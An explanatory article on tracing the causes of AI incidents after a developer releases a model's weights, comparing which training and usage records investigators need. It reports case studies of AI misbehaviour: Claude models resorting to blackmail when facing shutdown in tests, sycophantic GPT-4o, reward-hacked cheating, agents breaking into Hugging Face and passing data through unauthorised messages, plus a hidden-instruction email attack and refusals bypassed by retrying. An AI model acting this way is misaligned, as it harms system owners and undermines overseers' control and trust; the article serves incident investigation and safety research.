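# Who answers for an open-weight model after release: finding the causes of incidents when the developer has moved on

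## What does a developer give up when it publishes a model's weights?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Some developers keep a model closed, which means they keep the weights to themselves and sell access through their own service or a partner's. Others release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. A prominent recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has about three trillion weights according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

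When a model does harm, most of the evidence about why it did so is created while the developer trains it and while somebody runs it. A developer that publishes the weights seldom publishes the training records too, and it may never hear of the people who run the model.

### How developers make a model, and what each step leaves behind

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large collection of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This value is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token and close to zero when it confidently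 predicts the right one. The collection used for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), holds six trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*.

After pretraining, a developer has the training text, the code that filtered it, a log of the run and usually a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Many developers divide pretraining into phases. Olmo 3 went through an initial phase, then one weighted towards mathematics and programming, then one on long documents. The DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *OLMo 3*, lists checkpoints from each.

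A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions dependably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes or collects example conversations and trains the model to reproduce the answers in them, using the same method as in pretraining. The record of this stage is the set of examples, with any note of which person or other model wrote them.

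Reinforcement learning usually follows, without a right answer for the model to copy. The model generates answers to a prompt, and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward signal. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and so raise the model's average score, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. If the grader happens to favour flattery, the model will learn to flatter, even if the developer didn't intend it.

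The record of reinforcement learning, which consists of the prompts, the answers, the scores and the grader itself, is probably the hardest training record to replace. An outsider can still find much of the web text used in pretraining, but the answers a model gave halfway through reinforcement learning exist only where the developer stored them. A model's training history can also begin with an earlier model. Franzen describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, so a question about the newer model may lead back to the older one.

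A model's weights do nothing until someone loads them onto hardware. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs the model in a product or service, normally places a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions about tone, subject matter and limits. The deployer may also connect tools, such as web search or a database, and decide which actions need a person's approval. These choices can matter as much as the weights. Buytaert (2026) points out in *Responsibility follows control* that a model inside a coding agent can generate a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions that people have set in the agent, the computer and the database. The deployer also decides whether to keep a record of the model's use: the system prompt, settings and permissions in force at the time, and logs of what users asked, what the model answered and which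 tools it called.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open releases

Many models called "open source" are open only in their weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the label overstates how transparent these releases are, since nobody can rebuild the model without the training code and data. Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the "data recipe" the definition requires.

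A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its weights, training data and training code, and often with intermediate checkpoints. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* also lists training logs. The model is small by current standards. Its larger version has 32 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Who holds it | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
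| Weights | The developer, and partners that host the model | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Training data | The developer | Usually the developer alone | Anyone |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The developer | Usually the developer alone | Often anyone, for the stages the developer publishes |
| Reward signals | The developer | Usually the developer alone | Anyone, as far as the published code and logs cover them |
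| System prompts | The developer for its own apps; business customers for theirs | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
| Usage logs | The developer or its hosting partner; business customers for their own products | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep any | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep any |

The last two rows are the same for open-weight and fully open models. Publishing the training data helps an investigator understand how a model came to be as it is, but not what it was doing on the day of the incident, whose instructions it was following, or which tools it was using.

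### Control after release

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers or a partner's. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the operator can monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, and identify and block users. If the model begins to misbehave, the developer can rewrite the system prompt of its own products, add a classifier (a separate model that screens requests or answers), restore an earlier version of the weights, or take the model off the market.

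A developer that publishes a model's weights loses several powers over every copy that someone else runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, lists them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026): the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses are found, control who has access, and withdraw the model. AISI calls the loss permanent. A copy on someone else's machine doesn't have to send anything back to the developer, and a new system prompt changes only the developer's own service. People who have the old version can ignore a corrected one, and taking down the download page leaves existing copies in circulation.

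Behaviour learned in training, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, remains in the published weights, but it offers little protection. When AISI's testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it occasionally refused, but they got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes layering safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. When others run a copy of the model, its developer controls only the training layer, and the other safeguards exist only if the deployer builds them.

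AISI counts it as a benefit that open weights give users a dependable base no provider can alter or retire. This also helps investigators. Solaiman and colleagues note that the model behind a closed service can change without notice, and outsiders may then have no way to test the version that caused the harm. With an open-weight model, anyone who knows which file was running and has a copy can load it years later.

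A developer that publishes a model's weights can still offer the model as a service. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), written that day. For those twelve days, it was in practice a closed model. Since then, Moonshot can still monitor, correct or switch off the version on its own servers, but not copies running elsewhere. Whether a developer can monitor an open-weight model therefore depends on whose servers handle the request.

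### How widely people use open-weight models

By late 2026, open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Developers may have reached those scores sooner with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best private systems could be longer.

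In computer security the gap looks somewhat wider. AISI put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, and the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight models*). The two used different tests and models, so the later figure isn't evidence that the gap is growing.

Estimates of how much open-weight models are used vary widely depending on where use is measured. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from dozens of developers, reports in its *State of AI 2026* (2026) that open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, though closed models, which cost more, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports an open-weight share of 56% in August on a similar service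 run by the company Vercel. Large companies have adopted open-weight models later but quickly. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November at the data company Databricks, counting only the models that Databricks hosts itself.

These counts exclude people who use a closed developer's own app, which would lower the open-weight share, and copies that run on private machines, which would raise it, so the overall split is uncertain. Still, it is clear enough that open-weight models now do a large part of the world's routine AI work. Mozilla's 2026 survey of software developers is consistent with this. In it, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

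### The people involved, and three questions to keep apart

A single company may train a closed model, host it and sell the finished product. Open release tends to divide these roles among several parties. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, maps the roles. Five of them matter for incidents.

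The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. A hosting platform makes it available to others. Some platforms, such as Hugging Face, distribute the files, others run the model on their own machines for paying customers, and some do both. Partnership on AI observes that a platform that runs models may be able to monitor their use much as an application's builder can. A modifier trains the model further, merges it with another or compresses it, which produces a derivative model. The deployer puts a model into a product or service, and the user types the request. One organisation may fill several of these roles.

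The platforms that run models will hold many logs. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the hardware to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of the time, cost at least $256,000, excluding the servers. Most users will rent such hardware rather than buy it, so a record may exist outside the deployer's own files. However, some small models can run on a personal computer without leaving a record with anyone else.

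An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This includes misuse, such as when someone loses money to a fraudulent email that a model wrote on request, even though the model did not malfunction. An incident may have several root causes, which are factors that produced the behaviour and whose removal would prevent it from happening again.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on an open-weight model that a small company has fine-tuned on medical conversations, and the assistant tells a customer to take twice the safe dose. The small company's conversations may have contained a wrong figure. The original developer's grader may have scored confident answers higher than cautious ones, or the chain's system prompt may have forbidden the assistant to refer customers to a doctor. Several of these causes could also have combined.

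A party that did not cause the harm may still have been able to prevent it. The chain could have had a pharmacist check every answer about doses, even if the fault lay in training it had no part in. Who is answerable, meaning who must explain, repair or pay, depends on law and contract. It need not be the party that made the mistake, although Buytaert and others argue that responsibility should follow control.

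Only the question of cause depends directly on the records of training and use. In the pharmacy case, an investigator could read the system prompt at the chain's offices and ask the small company for its conversations. The original developer would have the grader and its scores, but it may never have heard of either business and may have stopped maintaining the model.

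## Which records does it take to find the cause of unwanted behaviour?

An investigator starts with a harmful output and a list of things that might have produced it. For the pharmacy assistant, that list includes the fine-tuning conversations, the original developer's grader and the chain's system prompt, and the investigator needs a different record to check each one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records can be used to test which causes. The paper is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, but much of its framework also applies to ordinary chatbots.

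### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues define a system factor as a cause that lies in how people built the system and stays the same from one use to the next. System factors include training data, human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input and passes its output to tools. A contextual factor is something particular to one use, such as a vague request, a tool that wasn't working, or a web page with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. A cognitive error is a visible failure in handling the task, in which the agent overlooks or misinterprets something, chooses a poor course of action, or carries out a good one badly. The term comes from cognitive science, but they do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

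One incident can involve all three. Suppose the pharmacy assistant looked up the medicine in the chain's database, misread the table it got back, and told a child's parent the adult dose. The misreading is a cognitive error. It may have happened because the database returned the table without its headings, which is a contextual factor, and because the fine-tuning conversations never dealt with children, which is a system factor. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other factors, so an investigator who stops at the misreading hasn't found anything that someone could fix.

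The framework lists three kinds of information for testing these causes. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including the reasoning trace, the text that many models generate while working towards an answer. System documentation and access include descriptions of the training, a change log for each version, and the means to run the system again under the same conditions. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, its state, and the errors it returned.

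Investigators can use change logs and training documents to test system factors, but not the circumstances of a particular day. The reverse is true of users' prompts and tool records. Reasoning traces, answers and actions can provide evidence about all three groups of causes, so activity logs are probably the most useful records to keep. Investigators should still treat reasoning traces with care, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

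Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs by default, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the model version. They could delete the logs after an initial period unless an investigation needs them, and keep them longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. For each tool, they should record what the agent tried to do, how it got access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before, during and after use. Developers should also document their training methods, data, tests and safeguards, and record in the change log which data, feedback and learning methods they used for each update. For severe incidents, they should be ready to give investigators secure access to the version of the system that was running at the time.

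In practice, record-keeping in 2025 was more limited. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. If an incident comes to light after two months, there may be no log of it.

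Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why investigators need logs. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, they could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. These faults need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the logs and reasoning traces.

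After an open-weight release, the developer can still keep its change log and the deployer its activity logs, but usually neither has both. If a separate modifier has trained the model further, that modifier holds a second change log.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but the search for its cause is one of the most detailed public investigations of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes that search, each step of which depended on a different record.

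OpenAI began with usage traffic. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

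Mentions of creatures such as goblins became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It therefore produced about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of the traffic, since (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78. If the model had just picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

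The next record was the system prompt behind the Nerdy personality. It called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures, and the company thought the prompt explained only some of the quirkiness. Mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

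OpenAI had used a separate reward signal to teach the model the Nerdy style. Using Codex, its coding agent, the company compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The answers with these words received higher Nerdy rewards in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, the difference can't be due to some tasks prompting more mentions of goblins. However, the grader may have been rewarding playfulness in general, with goblins more common in playful answers. OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

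OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. The company therefore tracked how often goblins were mentioned during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The habit may have spread through the fine-tuning data. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that earns high scores in one round can be trained into the model in the next. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

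Together these records are strong evidence that the Nerdy reward was a cause, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without that reward while keeping everything else the same. Its product changes were a partial test. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's traffic when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, as expected if the personality had been producing many of them. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so this fits the idea that training had spread the habit beyond the personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model doesn't mention goblins, that alone won't show which change was responsible.

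### What the weights alone would have revealed

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are closed models. Had OpenAI published their weights and nothing else, an outsider could have repeated only part of the investigation.

| Record OpenAI used | What someone with only the weights could do |
|---|---|
| Usage traffic | Generate answers to test questions and count the creature words, without learning how often real users met them |
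| "Nerdy" system prompt | Run the model with and without a playful prompt; testing the real one requires a copy of it |
| Reward scores | Nothing |
| Mention rates during training | Measure the finished model only, with no checkpoints to compare |
| Fine-tuning data | Nothing directly, since the examples are not part of the download |

An outsider could therefore have established that the newer model mentions goblins more often than the older one, that a playful prompt increases the mentions, and that they persist without such a prompt. These findings would be enough for a deployer who wants to suppress the mentions, but they would not show whether the goblins came from fantasy stories in the pretraining text, from people who rated whimsical answers highly, or from a reward for one personality.

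Researchers without training records have met the same limit when studying other habits. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) covers several studies that measured how the vocabulary of scientific writing changed as AI use spread, and it lists the mechanism behind the overused words as unsettled. Counting words in published abstracts can show that a habit exists, but not which stage of training produced it.

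### Several training changes, or none

The goblin investigation found one main suspected cause. A year earlier, OpenAI had faced a problem that seemed to come from a combination of causes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

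OpenAI first said, as quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes in the update, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

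Causes that work in combination are hard to find by testing one change at a time. Suppose three changes each dilute the primary reward a little, and sycophancy becomes noticeable only when all three are present. Each change would pass if tested alone. Removing any one of them from the finished update would stop the noticeable sycophancy, so all three would count as root causes even though none is sufficient by itself. To be sure of finding such a combination, a developer would have to train a version for every possible combination of changes, or 8 versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

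OpenAI does not report having done this. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which shows that the cause was somewhere in the update but not which change mattered. Identifying that change requires a list of the changes and the weight that each reward signal carried. The cause may not be obvious even with both records, and Ezell and colleagues cite this case as one that puzzled the developer itself.

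An incident the following month apparently came from a change to the system prompt, not from training. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI reversed it, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and that Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub.

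The public explanation depends on xAI's own account, but the behaviour began suddenly, concerned a single topic and lasted only hours, which fits a changed prompt much better than a change in training. If xAI's account is right, an investigator would have found nothing wrong with Grok's weights but would have found the cause quickly in the prompt's edit history. With an open-weight model, the deployer may be the only party that knows when the prompt changed.

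### Why older Claude models resorted to blackmail

A third kind of explanation combines something a model learned early with something later training failed to correct. In tests published in 2025, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, an AI system working for a company learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account for the public.

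Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong things. Training in other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on behaviour from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was "largely responsible". Nearly all of the relevant safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chat conversations without tools, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools.

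Several experiments support this. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. It should have risen if the rewards had been reinforcing blackmail. In a related test on sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go, especially when nothing ties the AI character to the Claude of its safety training.

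They then tried to change those expectations directly. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and then gave it ordinary chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The model misbehaved less than one trained without the stories. A larger collection, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

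The evidence against the second explanation, that the behaviour is a side effect of training in other skills, is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues rejected it partly because good behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, and the reduced post-training run also concentrated on alignment data. Neither could show how large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming or computer use would have affected behaviour.

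The source of the expectations is even less certain. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned them from science fiction. News coverage was less cautious. Ars Technica ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as believing that internet text portraying AI as evil was "the original source". Kutasov and colleagues do not report pretraining a model without such text.

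A successful remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem either. Before using the stories, Anthropic had tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the test, keeping only answers in which the model behaved well. This lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, which suppressed the misbehaviour in the test without removing its cause. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

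### Testing a suspected cause

To demonstrate a cause, someone has to change the suspected ingredient and see whether the behaviour changes too, because an explanation can fit everything known about an incident and still be wrong. The usual test is an ablation: running or training the system again without the ingredient while keeping everything else as close as possible to the original. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p* with the ingredient and *q* without it, the difference *p* − *q* estimates how much the ingredient contributes in that setting.

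A second Grok incident shows that a reasonable guess about the cause can be wrong. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had just added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The line's timing and wording made it an obvious suspect. Two days after her report, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from xAI, which had run "multiple ablations and experiments" on Grok's instructions and blamed three other lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, which could lead it to echo a hateful post. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*,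 xAI said that an update had mistakenly restored these outdated instructions and that they were live for 16 hours.

Removing a line from a prompt takes seconds and requires no training, so anyone with an open-weight model and the deployer's full prompt can run this kind of ablation. Removing something from the training data requires training the model again, starting close to the beginning if it was pretraining data.

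In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion that stories of evil AI make models misbehave. They pretrained small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, on collections of text that differed only in their content about AI. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a choice between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misbehaving action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. On a second set of questions, the rates were 40% and 22%.

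The drop of 14 to 18 percentage points is direct evidence that text about AI contributes to such choices. But most of the misbehaviour on the first set remained, so this text cannot be the whole cause. The filter flagged and removed about 9% of the pretraining data. This was far more than science fiction and included general discussion of AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of novels from that of news reports or research papers.

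Tice and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding good examples than by removing the suspected cause. When they left the web text unfiltered and mixed in invented documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate on the first set fell from 45% to 9%. So Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI could have reduced Claude's blackmail whatever had caused it.

Later training can also change the effect of earlier training data. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate on the first set from 45% to 51%. But after all the models had the same post-training, the model trained on these documents misbehaved less than the one trained on ordinary text. In a related experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents about the values a developer wants a model to have. Two models with identical alignment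 fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. An investigator who had only the fine-tuning data might look for the cause in the wrong place.

Tice and colleagues used only one-off multiple-choice questions and models far smaller than current leading ones. They could not afford to repeat each run with different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on the H100, a widely used AI chip, which is more than two years on a single chip. Repeating the test on a leading model would cost many times more.

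A reward ablation can be narrower and require fewer resources. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from October 2026, reports a test close to the one missing from the goblin case.

 The experiments in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) involve two judges, models that score another model's answers and differ in a hidden preference, for instance between elephants and tigers. The model in training can pick up a judge's preference from the scores alone. To test how, the researchers had both judges score every answer and split the reward into two parts:

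- *c*, the average of the two scores, which the judges share
- *s*, half the difference between them, which reflects their differing preferences

They then trained on the reward *r* = *c* + *αs*. With *α* = 1 this is the first judge's score, and with *α* = 0 only the shared part, *c*, remains. In both set-ups tested this way, the preference no longer passed to the model at *α* = 0, although the model still learned the format of the task. The removed part, *s*, made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. In one case, a preference also stopped passing to the model when the researchers reworded the sentence that gave the judge its persona. An investigator may therefore need the exact text of a grader's instructions as well as its scores.

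For the goblins, an equivalent test would keep the Nerdy reward but cancel the part that depends on creature words, then retrain the model and count those words in its output. OpenAI had the grader and training set-up this requires, but someone with only the published weights would not.

Even a developer with all its records may not find a single cause. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Based on the models' reasoning traces, the company had first said that they seemed to believe the systems were part of a simulation. It then restarted the models from points within the logged incidents and changed the evidence they saw. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped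 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

Anthropic then searched its training records for the origin of this bias and found no definitive root cause. Milder forms appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards were probably not teaching the bias directly. Anthropic also resumed training from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, this time with more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, the severity of biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in this version and 4.1 in the released model, so the lack of such exercises had likely contributed. Anthropic could run this test without training from scratch only because it had kept the checkpoint.

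Developers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to a model's training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and misbehaved more than it had before this training. This shows that such exercises can produce the behaviour, but not that they did so in the actual incidents, and Anthropic does not believe they were the sole cause. Anyone with enough hardware can run this kind of experiment on an open-weight model by training it further. But to find out how the model would have behaved without something it has already learned, they need a checkpoint from before it learned it, or the data to train a new model.

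## What can outside investigators establish about a model that its developer still holds?

OpenAI could trace why its models mentioned goblins, and Anthropic why its models attempted blackmail, because each company already held the records, but an outside investigator has to ask for them. The most thorough test so far of what an outsider can learn this way began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform that distributes many open-weight models. Three groups investigated: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a small team from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. Conditions were favourable because OpenAI still had the models, kept extensive logs and cooperated.

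### What Hugging Face learned from its own logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in that a system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. A later forensic analysis counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

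Hugging Face had first tried closed models through their developers' services, which meant submitting real attack commands. The services' safety filters blocked this work because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials inside its systems. Access to the open weights helped the victim explain the behaviour of someone else's model, though an outsider may struggle to explain the behaviour of an open-weight model itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company's advice to other defenders to have an open-weight model ready before an incident.

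Hugging Face could not tell from the log whose agents they were. The agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and otherwise on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with some of its safeguards switched off for testing. Both possibilities that Hugging Face suggested were wrong: a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, and an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, but OpenAI held their instructions, their reasoning traces and the name of the model. Hugging Face had no suspect when it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

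### How OpenAI recognised its own models

OpenAI did not know either, although it had had warnings. Its technical report of 26 August describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to unexpected activity by agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, the company made repairs, and it resumed such tests on 7 July. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

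There was another alert on 19 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response to the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange the best detail of the whole story. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

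So the identification came from comparing two companies' records. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that their first accounts of the route into Hugging Face differed in important ways, as one might expect if each company knew its own systems best. By late July they were pooling their information, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's fuller analysis.

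If someone had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run the agents on rented machines, Hugging Face would have had the same log, but the matching records would have belonged to a stranger with strong reasons not to share them.

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

Knowing whose agents they were did not explain their behaviour, so OpenAI reviewed reasoning traces, actions and answers from millions of attempts at tasks during the models' reinforcement learning.

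It found that training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not supposed to see. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and was rewarded. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. Probing the surrounding computer systems for tools outside the task had also earned rewards, and it became more common in one of those runs. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that passed on data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of legitimate training in which agents cooperate through an official tool.

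The test also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's evaluations no model had solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

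This is stronger evidence of a cause in training than Anthropic found for Claude's break-ins, because here the behaviour increased during training. It is still weaker than evidence from an ablation, because OpenAI does not report training a version of the model without the rewarded cheating. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, and a more persistent model might try more forbidden routes even if cheating had never been rewarded.

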